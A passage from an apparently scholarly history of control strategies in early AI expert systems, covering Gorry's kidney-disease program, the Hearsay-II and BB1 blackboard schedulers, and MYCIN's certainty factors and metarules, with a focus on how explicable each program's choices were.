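Gorry's program made the same decisions as kidney specialists in over 90% of the cases he tried, though he does not say how many there were. Norman Betaque and Gorry had reported about 90% in *Automating Judgmental Decision Making for a Serious Medical Problem* (1971). Gorry also ran the program with numbers from each of two experts. Each time, its decisions were closer to those of the expert who had supplied the numbers than the other expert's decisions were. Evidently, the lotteries used to elicit utilities had captured something of an individual's judgement, and the two experts disagreed in some cases.

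Gorry himself thought the evaluations were "strongly biased in favor of the program". A simple search through the options was bound to do well with few diseases, rigid definitions and a short list of tests and treatments. He was more interested in the failures. One patient had acute glomerulonephritis with severe high blood pressure, which is rare in that disease. The program diagnosed the glomerulonephritis correctly and chose the same treatment for it as the physicians, but the physicians also treated the blood pressure.

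The program failed here because it lacked an action that combined the two treatments, not because it used a single score. A modeller could add that action, but covering every pair of the eight treatments would take 28 new actions. Each pair would need its own outcome probabilities for 14 diseases, or 392 sets of estimates in all, unless the modeller assumed that the treatments work independently. Gorry asked how many such "minor modifications" the program would need before physicians could use it on real patients.

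Szolovits is harsher, saying the program "didn't work terribly well" because its builders had estimated the probabilities badly and the utility model was particularly poor, counting a patient who got slightly better the same as one who recovered. This criticism is compatible with the 90% agreement. The specialists' own judgements supplied the numbers, so agreement with specialists shows that the program reproduced their decisions on a narrow range of cases, not that the decisions were good for patients.

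### What a physician could ask and change

Gorry published a session from the congenital heart disease version, which let the user type ordinary English. The patient was about 65 and had no cyanosis (a blue tinge to the skin). Atrial septal defect, a hole between the upper chambers of the heart, already had a probability of 0.68. The user asked what other information was needed, and the program's first question was about the blood vessels at the root of the lungs. The user did not have that information, so the next question was about a particular heart murmur. The murmur was present, which raised the probability to 0.85.

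The program next asked about the heart's electrical axis, the overall direction of its current in an electrocardiogram. The axis pointed left, which moved atrioventricular communis, a larger defect in the middle of the heart, ahead of the previous leading diagnosis by 0.43 to 0.39. A second murmur raised it to 0.71. The program asked one more question, which the user could not answer, and then recommended that diagnosis.

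The user could ask for the current probabilities at any time during the session, so it was easy to see which finding had changed the diagnosis. But the program never explained why it asked a question. A programmer could have added explanations, because the program stored all the information used to calculate the entropy. For the kidney patient, an explanation might be: "If there is no protein in the urine, functional failure becomes three-quarters likely; if there is a lot, we can practically rule it out." Any physician can follow that explanation and dispute its probabilities.

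Recommendations about invasive tests are harder to explain. Suppose the biopsy in the earlier example, which is worth 350, has a toll of 300. The program could report both numbers, but it could not show the physician how much of the 300 is pain and how much is danger, because the specialist's choices between gambles produced only the total. A physician whose patient bleeds easily can raise the toll, but has to guess by how much. If the physician wants the program to give money less weight in every test, somebody has to go back to the specialist.

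Much of the program could change without new utilities. Gorry kept the medical figures in a separate part of the program, so he could replace one expert's probabilities with another's, or move to a different disease, without rewriting the rest. Probabilities may well need replacing. MIT OpenCourseWare summarises how a Bayesian program for appendicitis performed for de Dombal and colleagues in the 1970s and 1980s. It did badly with experts' estimates but better than doctors with real statistics. At a different hospital it did badly again until they retrained it on local data.

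The same slides describe a program that calculated its utilities from named parts. It was part of HELP, a medical computer system that Homer Warner described in a 1979 book. The program used a patient's age and salary, how active the patient's job required them to be, and the probability of appendicitis to estimate the dollar value of removing the appendix. Warner plotted how the case for operating changed when a day of good health was worth $140 instead of $70. Many physicians would object that a higher salary can affect the case for surgery, but they can see that it does and can remove salary from the calculation. HELP and the kidney program both reduced the choice to one number, but physicians could inspect the components of the utility only in HELP.

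Medical knowledge that was neither a probability nor a utility was the hardest to add. Blood in the urine is an important sign in acute renal failure, but a patient with a catheter will usually have it whatever the disease. To account for this, Gorry had to reprogram the system or adjust its numbers until it reached the conclusion that a physician would reach directly. Adjusting the numbers this way gives poor control, because the reason for the change appears nowhere in the program.

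### Rules, probabilities and the case for decision analysis

By June 1972 Gorry had spent several months studying how two leading kidney specialists used their knowledge. They relied on many rules of the form "if x is present and y is absent, then D is a good hypothesis to try", which let them consider only a few diseases at a time. They could state much of this knowledge clearly, but only when Gorry or the program made a mistake. He began a new program that accepted such rules as advice. It was meant to identify the facts and steps behind each conclusion so that an expert could correct them.

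Gorry took up the physician's difficulty again in a later research proposal. Gorry wrote that a doctor who knows something about the patient that a model leaves out cannot tell how to combine that knowledge with the model's result, because the doctor does not know what the program assumed or whether it has already counted that fact. Standard answers written in advance would help with some questions, but for the rest the doctor needs a consultant who understands the model. Gorry proposed to make the program that consultant. Gorry wanted to explain formal models, and considered some of them better than the average physician at problems that could be isolated from the rest of the patient's condition.

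Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, recall Gorry's change of direction as a rejection of older flowchart and probabilistic methods. Pauker, a physician with a decision analysis service at the New England Medical Center, was not hostile to decision analysis. Their original 1978 paper took the flowchart as the model of categorical reasoning, in which a finding leads to a fixed next step, and decision analysis as the model of probabilistic reasoning. They argued that an expert program would need both categorical reasoning to narrow the problem and probabilities to compare the remaining hypotheses and recommend treatment. The kidney program did nearly all its narrowing with probabilities. Its main categorical step was the switch at 95%, which gave physicians no information about kidneys.

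Despite the criticism, Gorry still considered decision analysis useful once a problem had been reduced to a small, well-defined choice of action. He thought only that it could not be the sole basis of a program for a field like kidney disease. In October 1973, more than a year after that verdict, *Decision analysis and clinical judgment* (Schwartz, Gorry and colleagues, 1973) recommended it to physicians for complex clinical situations. The paper argued that sound judgement requires both knowledge and skill in combining facts, and that medical schools taught the knowledge but paid little formal attention to the skill. A decision tree lets a teacher demonstrate that skill and a student criticise it.

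Some physicians also found the program's behaviour natural. When Szolovits demonstrated his reconstruction at a conference in the 1990s, a doctor said that it thought just as he did, but Szolovits doubted it. The doctor had recognised a sensible order of questions, but the program had produced that order without any of the rules that Gorry's specialists used.

### Cohen's remark of 1987

Fifteen years after Gorry's paper, Cohen wrote that several people had proposed using decision analysis to select a program's actions, but that all the proposals were in unpublished reports and he knew of none "that has actually been implemented and published". Gorry's program is a counterexample. It ran and was described in *Management Science* in 1971 and the *American Journal of Medicine* in 1973. The earlier version chose everything by expected utility. The 1973 version chose its questions by entropy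 but its invasive tests and treatments by expected utility. Warner's appendicitis program is another counterexample, though it decided only whether to operate.

Cohen expected such proposals to fail because decision analysis needs a complete model of every decision, and that reason holds up better. Gorry got a working program by leaving out most of the decision tree, but lost the guarantee of efficiency that Cohen saw as the benefit of the full analysis. Suppose a disease has a probability of 0.10, the physician would treat it above 0.30, and two independent tests are available, each of which triples the odds if positive. One positive result raises the probability to 0.25, still below the treatment threshold, while two raise it to 0.50. Neither test alone can change the decision, so a program that looks only one step ahead will order neither, even if the pair would be well worth doing.

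## Two blackboard systems: Hearsay-II's single score and BB1's separate ratings

When Cohen and his colleagues complained that numerical assessments hide the reasons for an action, they had in mind Hearsay-II, a program that interpreted speech. Its control decisions were about which inferences to draw, not which questions to ask a patient or which tests to pay for, so a bad decision wasted computing time or, at worst, produced a misinterpreted sentence. Gorry took his method of ranking treatments from decision analysis, whereas the designers of Hearsay-II wrote their own scoring equation and adjusted it by experiment. BB1, a later system by Barbara Hayes-Roth of Stanford, had the same general design but kept its criteria as separate, readable entries.

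### Knowledge sources and a scheduler

Hearsay-II and BB1 are both blackboard systems. Daniel Corkill compares such a system to a room of specialists, each of whom can contribute to the solution regardless of who else is there. In the program, the specialists are modules called knowledge sources, and the blackboard is a record that all of them can read and add to. Each knowledge source can do its part without the others, so programmers can add, improve or remove one without changing the rest. Rules like MYCIN's are also modular, but a knowledge source is a larger unit, which Cohen describes roughly as a set of rules that all look for the same kind of entry on the blackboard.

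His example is a medical program whose blackboard has four levels: the findings, the affected body system, the class of disease and the specific disease. One knowledge source might read the findings and suggest specific diseases. Another might wait until only a few diagnoses remain before suggesting a therapy.

A knowledge source that finds something to work on submits a proposal to the scheduler, the part of the program that decides which proposal to carry out. Every new entry on the blackboard can prompt several more proposals, so the scheduler cannot accept them all. Control decisions are unusually easy to see in a blackboard system because, unlike MYCIN, it must choose from a list of possible actions at every step.

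### Five criteria in one equation

Hearsay-II came out of a five-year programme of speech research that DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for. It evolved between 1971 and 1976, according to *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*, a 1986 survey by Penny Nii. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, presented it both as a solution to the problem of understanding speech and as a general framework for getting independent processes to cooperate. (This is Frederick Hayes-Roth, not Barbara.)

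The blackboard of Hearsay-II had time along one axis and levels of analysis along the other. The levels ran from the acoustic spectrum of the utterance at the bottom up through speech sounds, syllables, words and sequences of words to phrases. A typical knowledge source combined entries at one level into a hypothesis at a higher one. One such source used statistics on how often English words occur together. If the program had found "black" followed by something that might be "paper" or "pepper", these statistics could favour one of the two. Other knowledge sources worked downwards, predicting a word and then prompting a search for evidence of it at the lower levels.

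The recordings were noisy and the knowledge sources often made mistakes, so the program had to keep many weakly supported interpretations going at once. Following up all of them would have taken far too long. In *Focus of Attention in the Hearsay-II Speech Understanding System*, Hayes-Roth and Lesser (1977) stated the aim as reaching an arbitrarily low error rate while running as few knowledge sources as possible.

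The designers tried several strategies and found that one with two phases worked best. In the first phase, the program ran certain knowledge sources in a fixed order to analyse the signal and suggest some words. It kept the likeliest words and went on to the second phase, in which the scheduler compared proposals from all levels of the blackboard, carried out the best one and then compared them again. Cohen lists five criteria for this comparison:

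| Criterion | Proposals it favours |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Those from knowledge sources that are reliable and cheap to run |
| Validity | Those that work from the most trustworthy data |
| Significance | Those that make a kind of inference the designers had marked as important |
| Goal satisfaction | Those that serve a current goal, such as finding a word for one stretch of speech |
| Competition | The best of several alternatives |

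In practice, significance meant preferring grammar and meaning over sounds. The program moved up to phrases as soon as it could, instead of producing more low-level analyses of the same stretch of speech. Goals changed during a run, and one knowledge source was dedicated to setting them. Competition mattered most when two proposals offered the same result, because carrying out one made the other unnecessary.

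These criteria are control features, and Cohen points out that other programs used them too. A physician would recognise most of them as good sense. But Hearsay-II combined them in one complex equation to calculate the worth of each proposal. Besides parameters for the criteria, the equation contained constants the designers had tuned by experiment. Other factors affected whether the program pursued one interpretation in depth or spread its effort over several, and still others kept it from getting stuck.

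One way Hearsay-II could get stuck was to stagnate, which happened when further work on part of an utterance no longer made its interpretation more certain. The program could detect this and switch to a more productive area.

The other danger, quiescence, arose when no remaining proposal met the scheduler's threshold. The scheduler might, for example, carry out a proposal only if its rating was above 75. Cohen gives three reasons to distrust such a threshold: the rating rests on uncertain data, the designers chose the threshold by experiment and 65 might have worked better, and a threshold that suits most situations may be too strict in an important one. In response to quiescence, Hearsay-II lowered the threshold so that a proposal it had passed over could go ahead.

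### Reading a strategy from its settings

Hayes-Roth and Lesser considered this scheme very flexible. In a passage Cohen quotes, they said that small modules could produce many different overall policies by adjusting goals and thresholds and by responding in their own ways to stagnation and quiescence. Cohen agreed that this was possible but said it was not easy. People could not readily tell from the settings which strategy the program would follow. They also could not see how the settings depended on one another, so they could not always predict the effect of a change or find the change that would give the result they wanted.

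This goes further than the complaint about hidden reasons, because a program could explain each of its choices and its programmers might still be unable to predict what it would do over a whole run.

Hearsay-II's best-known strategy, "island-driving", shows the difficulty. The program first established some words it was fairly sure of, then worked outwards from these islands into the uncertain stretches between them. This suits noisy data, provided the material has enough internal structure for the certain parts to help with the uncertain ones. But Cohen notes that the strategy emerged from a sequence of local scheduling decisions. The equation contained no instruction to start with the most certain words, so anyone who wanted to know whether the program would do so had to work it out from the parameters or watch it run.

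After significant tuning, the designers, Hayes-Roth and Lesser, thought that their settings were probably not optimal and that it was "clearly impossible to determine what optimal values are". They considered only their general approach universally valid. Judging particular settings would have to wait for major breakthroughs in their mathematical models.

Even a much simpler equation can respond wrongly to an adjustment. Suppose two proposals get marks out of 10 for the reliability of the knowledge source and the validity of its data. The program multiplies each mark by a weight of 5, adds the results and carries out only proposals that score above 72.

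| Proposal | Reliability | Validity | Worth | Worth if validity has a weight of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 75 | 84 |

At first only B qualifies. A programmer who thinks the program relies too much on poor data then raises the weight on validity to 6. This increases B's lead, but A now passes the threshold too, so the program will carry out the proposal with the worse data after it finishes B. The programmer should also have lowered the weight on reliability to 4, which would have made the totals 66 for A and 78 for B. If the program relaxes its threshold as Hearsay-II did, the programmer may never notice the mistake, because even with the old weights the program would have finished B, found nothing else that qualified, and lowered the threshold until A could go ahead.

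### How much of the criticism applies to decision analysis

Hearsay-II's designers found by trial and error how much each criterion should count towards a proposal's worth. They did not calculate an expected utility, which would have required them to list the possible results of running a knowledge source, give each a probability, and decide how much to value a correct interpretation compared with computing time. Their criteria do resemble parts of that calculation. Reliability and validity affect the chance of a good result, significance and goals affect its value, and efficiency accounts for computing time.

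A decision analyst would instead have asked how likely a proposal was to improve the final interpretation. Suppose a correct interpretation is worth 100 and each second of computing subtracts 1. If a knowledge source takes four seconds and has a 10% chance of turning a wrong interpretation into a correct one, with no risk of the reverse, running it is worth 10 − 4 = 6. The designers could check the 10% by running the knowledge source on recorded sentences, and the four seconds by timing it. They would also not need a separate criterion for competition, because once one knowledge source has settled what a word is, a rival has almost no chance of improving the interpretation, and the value of running it for four seconds falls to about −4.

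The criticism of Hearsay-II's tuning doesn't apply to a well-founded expected utility. Hearsay-II's weights had no meaning outside the equation, so the only way to test one was to run the program and see whether it did better. The man with the gangrenous foot, by contrast, could say whether 850 was the right value for life without the foot, because the number represented his own preference. The better mathematical models that Hayes-Roth and Lesser hoped for would have been rather like decision analysis.

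They had good reason not to use it, though. Whether one small inference will improve the interpretation of a sentence depends on which inferences the program makes afterwards, and speech was difficult because there were so many possible combinations. This is Cohen's objection that decision analysis needs a complete model of each decision. An estimate that ignores most of these combinations may be little better than a tuned constant. The −2,500 that Gorry's program assigned to an unchanged patient had a meaning, but Szolovits still thought the utility model was poor.

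Cohen's complaint about reading a strategy does apply to a program that maximises expected utility, because nobody wrote down its overall pattern of behaviour either. A physician could agree with every probability and utility in a model of chest pain without realising that together they put a trial of drugs before the stress test. Working through the decision tree would reveal this, but that is hardly practical for a whole workup, as it is for a decision about one bad foot.

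### BB1's control blackboard

Cohen thought the ideas behind Hearsay-II were powerful however one implemented them, and he did not blame the blackboard design for the program's equation. He cited BB1 as an elegant way to make the control strategy explicit.

BB1, which Barbara Hayes-Roth described in papers of 1984 and 1985, has two blackboards. One holds the developing solution. The other, the control blackboard, holds a plan for the program's own actions, which special knowledge sources write and revise. *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture* (Johnson and Hayes-Roth, 1987) traces such a plan in PROTEAN, a BB1 program that works out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from biochemical constraints.

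BB1 repeats a cycle of three steps. It carries out the chosen action, which changes one of the two blackboards. It then updates the list of pending actions and rates all of them against the current control plan. Finally, it schedules the action with the highest rating. Actions that revise the plan are on the same list, so BB1 uses one procedure both to work on the protein and to decide how to work on it. An action that changes the plan may also change the criteria for rating the next one.

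The plan consists of broad strategies and more specific entries called foci. A focus describes a kind of action the program should currently favour. PROTEAN assembles a protein around one fixed piece, the anchor. "Anchoring" another piece means finding the places where it could lie relative to the anchor. One focus in Johnson and Hayes-Roth's account favours positioning such pieces with strong constraints.

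Suppose a pending action would anchor a random coil, an irregular stretch of the protein, to a particular helix. PROTEAN rates the action by comparing it with each part of the focus's description. Anchoring is a kind of positioning, the coil is a suitable piece, and the action concerns the right arrangement, but the constraints are only moderately strong. A biochemist could follow and dispute each step of this comparison, which was not possible with the expert's 0.6 on the rule about elderly investors. For instance, the biochemist could argue that the constraints are stronger than PROTEAN rated them.

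When several foci are active, BB1 combines an action's ratings into one overall rating, or priority. Johnson and Hayes-Roth do not print the formula, but the control blackboard in their example has an entry called "integration and scheduling rules", which suggests that the method of combining ratings was part of the visible plan. The simplest such method would be a weighted sum, like the additive form in utility theory. Whatever the formula, BB1 compares one number per action, as Hearsay-II did, but the criteria behind that number remain on the control blackboard in words.

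### Eight cycles of work on a protein

Johnson and Hayes-Roth traced PROTEAN's work on the lac repressor headpiece, the part of a bacterial protein that binds to DNA. By cycle 27, the plan included a focus on anchoring long, inflexible pieces with strong constraints. Another focus favoured "yoking" such pieces, which means using the constraints between two anchored pieces to rule out some of their possible positions.

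The highest-rated action on the list was to yoke helix 2 and helix 3, with a priority of 196. The program could not do this yet because it had not anchored helix 3. It therefore carried out the best action that was possible, which was to anchor helix 2, with a priority of 92. The next seven cycles led back to the yoking:

| Cycle | What PROTEAN did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Anchored helix 2 | This was the highest-rated action it could carry out |
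| 28 | Added a focus on restricting helix 2 | Anchoring had left too many possible positions |
| 29 | Added a focus on getting helix 3 anchored | The yoking could not start without it |
| 30 | Anchored helix 3 | This action rated highest against the five active foci |
| 31 | Dropped the focus on helix 3 | It had served its purpose |
| 32 | Restricted helix 2 to a sample of its positions | This action rated highest against the remaining foci |
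| 33 | Dropped the focus on restricting helix 2 | It had served its purpose |
| 34 | Yoked helices 2 and 3 | The two original foci gave it a high priority |

The entries on the control blackboard show why the program anchored helix 3 at cycle 30. At that point the plan favoured actions that would anchor helix 3, because yoking helices 2 and 3 had a high priority and required helix 3 to be anchored first. The yoking had a high priority because the plan favoured yoking long, inflexible pieces with strong constraints between them. The whole explanation uses terms that the program used to make the choice, so it avoids the weakness of Cohen's endorsements, whose English labels might have little to do with what a program did.

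Johnson and Hayes-Roth said BB1's ability to explain its actions depended critically on its control architecture, and cited other reports that demonstrated it. Cohen called BB1's plans "easily read and easily explained". Neither article describes a test in which biochemists or anyone else used the explanations. The case for them rests on the contents of the control blackboard, which holds considerably more information than a Hearsay-II parameter.

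Johnson and Hayes-Roth attribute the score of 196 to the preference for yoking, but a reader needs the individual ratings and the rule for combining them to understand why the yoking scored more than twice as much as the anchoring. Even these would not justify the preference itself, because the foci specify that the program should yoke certain pieces but not why this is a good way to assemble a protein.

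### What the combined rating adds

BB1 also gives some support to adding criteria up. Anchoring helix 3 fitted two foci, the general one on anchoring and the temporary one on positioning that helix. Restricting helix 2 fitted only the focus on restriction. If the first action rated 90 and 100 on its two foci and the second rated 100 on its one, a program that compared only their best ratings could not choose between them. Adding the ratings would favor the first action by 190 to 100.

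Medicine has many actions like this. Cohen observes that every action produces evidence, so a program can choose an action for both its effects and the evidence it produces. A rule based only on protection or only on evidence would undervalue the vasodilators in the chest-pain case.

A weighted sum can also favour an action that does little for the most important focus. Suppose three foci have weights of 5, 3 and 3. An action rated 3, 8 and 8 on them totals 63 and beats one rated 10, 0 and 0, which totals 50.

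Johnson and Hayes-Roth recognised this difference when they designed two ways for BB1 to reason backwards from a goal. Enable-Priority-Action starts from an action with a high overall rating that the program cannot yet carry out, and posts foci to make it possible, as happened at cycle 29. Satisfy-Priority-Focus starts from an important focus for which the program has no suitable action ready. They noted that the two methods would favour the same kinds of action if only one focus was very important, but might favour different ones if several were. The second method would be impossible if BB1 had only the totals, so separate criteria are useful for the program's own reasoning as well as for its users. At the time of writing, they had implemented only the first method.

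### Changing the plan

Knowledge sources can post and remove foci as conditions change. This helps with a problem from the example of three medical tests, where the weight of 0 on money stayed in place after the urgent case was over. In PROTEAN, one knowledge source posted the focus on restricting helix 2 when the number of positions became unmanageable, and another removed it once the number had come down. Similarly, a medical program in BB1 could have one knowledge source drop the preference for cheap tests when a patient's case became urgent and another restore it when the patient was stable.

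This would not remove the other surprise in that example, the switch to the angiogram. BB1's plan would show the physician that the preference for cheap tests was turned off and that discomfort still counted. The physician would have to compare the ratings to learn that the angiogram would be preferred.

The same limit applies to small changes in a focus. A biochemist who disagrees with PROTEAN's preference for long helices can find the word "long" in the plan and delete it. Nothing in Hearsay-II's equation was as easy to find or as clear in its purpose. But the program chooses its next action from the ratings against all the foci together, and the ratings against the other foci stay the same, so the biochemist may not know what it will do without that preference.

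PROTEAN could make certain preferences predictable by not trading them off against others. It had what Johnson and Hayes-Roth call an overriding preference for control actions, so at cycles 28 and 29 it revised its plan before doing any more work on the protein. It also refused to start an action whose conditions were not met, however high the rating, so it did not perform the yoking action at cycle 27 despite that action's rating of 196. A physician who never wants an angiogram before a stress test would probably be better served by such a condition than by a large penalty for pain, since a sufficiently informative angiogram could outweigh the penalty.

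BB1's plan thus relies a good deal on conditional rules, which determine when a criterion begins and stops applying. BB1 then uses the combined rating to choose among the actions possible at that moment. Hearsay-II also changed its goals during a run and lowered its thresholds when it was stuck, but these adjustments acted on an equation that people could hardly read. According to Johnson and Hayes-Roth, Hearsay-II had also combined several kinds of control reasoning much like PROTEAN's. Its designers had built each kind separately for speech, whereas BB1 provided them in a general form that other programs could use. The same mechanisms worked in FEATURE, a program that looked for interesting features of protein structures.

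### The cost in computing time

This planning takes time. In the first nine cycles of PROTEAN's run, numbered 0 to 8, only cycle 5 changed the protein model, creating an empty arrangement to put the pieces in. The other eight set up or revised the plan. Of the eight cycles from 27 to 34, four worked on the protein and four on the plan.

Counting cycles overstates the time spent on planning if changing the plan is much quicker than acting on the protein. If changing the plan took one second and positioning a helix took ten, for instance, the four planning cycles would add only 10% to the time for the other four. At that rate, planning would save time overall if it avoided more than one protein action in eleven.

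Garvey, Cornelius and Hayes-Roth (1987), in *Computational Costs Versus Benefits of Control Reasoning*, tested whether control reasoning saves more time than it takes. They varied the control knowledge in PROTEAN and compared how long it took to solve a problem, both in total and for separate parts of the process. They concluded that control reasoning was worthwhile, and Johnson and Hayes-Roth likewise reported that its computational advantages seemed to outweigh its overhead. However, the experiment did not compare a readable plan with a single tuned equation for the same task. It supports the view that a program should think about what to do next, but it does not separate the benefit of a good strategy from the overhead of keeping that strategy in a form people can read.

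For a medical program, the balance would be more favourable still, since a few extra seconds of computing are trivial beside an unnecessary angiogram.

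## MYCIN's metarules and NEOMYCIN's diagnostic tasks

Hearsay-II's strategy was hard to read because it was written as an equation. MYCIN's rules were in readable English, but a reader could not tell from them why the program asked one question before another. Cohen describes a strong belief that an expert system's power came from its knowledge of the subject, and that a simple method such as backward chaining was enough to control it. Randall Davis and William Clancey, who both worked on MYCIN at Stanford, tried to improve on this. Davis added rules about how to use the other rules, and Clancey rebuilt the program as NEOMYCIN, in which the diagnostic strategy had its own rules.

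### Asking MYCIN why

Whenever MYCIN asked a question, the user could type WHY instead of answering. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) gives an example in which the program asks whether a patient called Mary lives in a crowded environment. When the user types WHY, MYCIN lists what it has already established: Mary has meningitis, the infection is bacterial, and no organisms showed up in the stained sample of her spinal fluid. If she also lives in a crowded environment, that is weak evidence (strength 0.2) for the bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis*. If the user types WHY again, MYCIN shows the rule one level higher, which needs a list of likely organisms to choose a treatment. The HOW command shows the lower-level rules that the program used or could use to reach a conclusion.

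This explanation is accurate and tells a physician far more than Gorry's kidney program did, but it covers only what MYCIN will use the answer for. MYCIN could not explain why it had determined that the infection was meningitis before considering whether it was bacterial, or why it asked about crowding at that point. Clancey's *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* points out that the program treated every WHY as a question about which rule needed the answer and what that rule would conclude. Davis, who had written this part of MYCIN, knew that the program did not contain the knowledge needed to answer a WHY about its plan.

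### The strategy inside the rules

One of MYCIN's rules has five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five conditions hold, there is evidence for two bacteria, *Diplococcus pneumoniae* with a strength of 0.3 and *E. coli* with 0.2. Only the fifth condition expresses the medical knowledge that alcoholism makes these infections more likely. Clancey calls the fourth, which concerns age, a screening clause. MYCIN checks the conditions in order and stops when one fails, so the age condition prevents it from asking whether a small child drinks. The first three make the program determine whether there is meningitis, and then whether it is bacterial, before it considers particular bacteria.

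The order of the conditions makes no logical difference. Moving the fifth condition to the front would leave the rule's conclusions unchanged, but MYCIN would then ask about alcohol whatever the patient's age, and before it knew whether the patient had meningitis. The rule doesn't show this effect, because a medical fact, a social assumption and a strategic step are all written in the same form. About 40 rules shared this pattern, so changing the sequence would have meant finding and rearranging all of them.

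The order of the rules, which nobody had chosen, also affected the questions. MYCIN collected every rule about the current goal and tried them in numerical order. In one consultation that *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* reproduces, MYCIN asked about crowding because of rule 533 and alcoholism because of rule 535. It then asked about ear infections and whether the patient's spleen had been removed, and didn't ask about burns until rule 578. The patient did have burns, which leave people vulnerable to *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that often causes fatal infections, so a physician would have had good reason to ask about them first.

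The late question did not affect the diagnosis, since MYCIN tried every rule anyway, and the program did well in formal evaluations. But a student who copied the order of its questions would have learned an order that was partly meaningful and partly meaningless. To separate the two, Clancey drew the rules as a tree and listed the goals in the order the program completed them. He found that MYCIN first determined whether there was an infection, then what kind, then whether it was bacterial, then which bacteria to treat. It worked from the general to the specific, a sensible strategy that none of the rules stated.

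### What a certainty factor meant

The 0.2 and 0.3 in these rules are certainty factors, numbers between −1 and 1 for how strongly a rule's evidence counts against or for its conclusion. If two rules with positive factors *x* and *y* support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines them as

CF = *x* + *y*(1 − *x*)

so that each new piece of evidence closes part of the remaining gap to 1. Two rules at 0.1 give 0.19, and three give 0.271. When a rule's conditions are themselves uncertain, MYCIN multiplies the rule's factor by its belief in the weakest of them.

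A few of these numbers were close to probabilities. The factors that relate the cause of meningitis to the patient's age, for example, came from published statistics. But *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, acknowledges that most factors mixed probability with costs and benefits. It gives the example of the rule about burns, which mentions only *Pseudomonas* although several organisms can infect a burned patient. MYCIN's rules gave *Pseudomonas* more weight because it is aggressive and resists most common antibiotics. A factor could also reflect doubt about the rule itself. A 0.2 might mean that the evidence raised the probability by 20%, or that the expert was only 20% sure of any connection.

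Suppose the factor for *Pseudomonas* in burned patients is 0.4 (an invented figure). If a new antibiotic made the infection easy to cure, the factor should fall, even if burned patients caught it as often as before. It should also fall if better dressings made the infection rarer but no less deadly. The person revising the rule could not tell how far to lower it in either case, because nobody recorded how much of the 0.4 was probability and how much was danger. A physician who saw the 0.4 in an explanation would probably take it all for probability. Decision analysis was more explicit than the rule-based program on this point, because an expected-utility calculation keeps the two separate, as P(*o* | *a*) and U(*o*), until it multiplies them.

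Certainty factors affected which questions MYCIN asked as well as what it concluded. If belief in a condition did not exceed the threshold of 0.2, MYCIN dropped the rule without asking about the remaining conditions. A small change to one rule could therefore affect whether MYCIN asked the questions needed for another rule.

Project members argued about this in emails in February 1976, which *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints. Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, relied on many weak clues with factors such as 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15, which had to exceed 0.2 when combined. Carli Scott reported that Yu had adjusted factors while looking for a scale that worked with the threshold and the combining formula. He now kept to that scale, and if the program went wrong, he looked for missing information instead of changing the factors. Clancey was still uneasy. He argued that if people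 changed a rule's factor to improve the program's behaviour, the rule was no longer an independent piece of knowledge. Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without hurting the performance of Yu's system.

The arithmetic partly supports these worries. Two clues at 0.1 combine to 0.19 and fall short of the threshold, whereas clues at 0.1 and 0.15 combine to 0.235 and pass. Bruce Buchanan also worried that Yu would come to depend on a formula the project hoped to improve. In about 1977, the project did change the formula for conclusions with evidence both for and against them. Under the old formula, eight or nine supporting rules could bring belief to 0.999, and a single contrary rule at 0.8 then reduced it to 0.199, just under the threshold. The new formula gives 0.995 for the same evidence.

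In 1979, however, Clancey and Greg Cooper found that the exact factors in MYCIN's rules had little effect on its choice of treatment. They reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every factor to a coarser scale. With only 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, MYCIN named the same organisms in five cases and changed the treatment in one. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of organisms changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. The treatment probably changed less often because one drug often works against many organisms. Clancey and Cooper compared only conclusions and treatments, not the questions that led to them.

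### Davis's metarules

With only a few hundred rules, MYCIN could try every relevant one. For larger programs, Davis proposed metarules, which order or exclude other rules instead of drawing conclusions about medicine. They were part of TEIRESIAS, a program he built so that experts could inspect and extend a knowledge base themselves.

Davis and Buchanan give an example of each kind in *Meta-Level Knowledge*. One metarule excludes rules. If a culture did not come from a sterile source, rules that refer to an earlier organism that may be the same as the current one will definitely not be useful. The other metarule orders rules. If the infection is a pelvic abscess, MYCIN should try rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria, before rules that mention gram-positive rods. This second metarule has a certainty factor of 0.4.

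When MYCIN takes up a goal, it collects the relevant rules, then looks for metarules attached to that goal. These shorten or reorder the list before MYCIN tries the remaining rules. Metarules pick out other rules by their content, so if a physician later adds a rule about Enterobacteriaceae, the second metarule will cover it without being changed. An excluded rule is still correct, but trying it would probably waste effort.

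Davis and Buchanan compared this with giving each rule a priority, say 6 for one group of rules and 5 for another. A reader of the program could not tell whether the first group was more useful or had to come first. If some event lowered the first group's priority to 4, the program would reverse the order by accident. They wrote that such a scheme reduces quite different factors to a single number, "with no record of how that number was reached". Cohen made almost the same objection to Hearsay-II.

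But metarules had numbers too. Davis and Buchanan considered it an advantage that metarules could conflict, because MYCIN's usual method of combining evidence would then decide between them. Suppose a second metarule put the gram-positive rods first, with a factor of 0.5, because the evidence for them was cheaper to get. The user could read both metarules, which is better than reading a priority of 6. But the only reason the program could give for following the second would be that 0.5 is greater than 0.4, and neither metarule records where its number came from.

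*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* also points out that the metarule about pelvic abscesses omits its justification, that Enterobacteriaceae are the more likely cause. The metarule applies a general principle, to consider common causes first, without stating it. Other infections have other common causes and would need their own metarules, and a student who read them all would still have to guess the principle. MYCIN's ordinary rules also omit reasons. The rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight does not mention the stained teeth it prevents, a trade-off that decision analysts later spelled out.

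Davis's metarules also applied only after MYCIN had chosen a goal. They could reorder the rules for identifying an organism, but they could not make MYCIN pause that task to take a fuller history.

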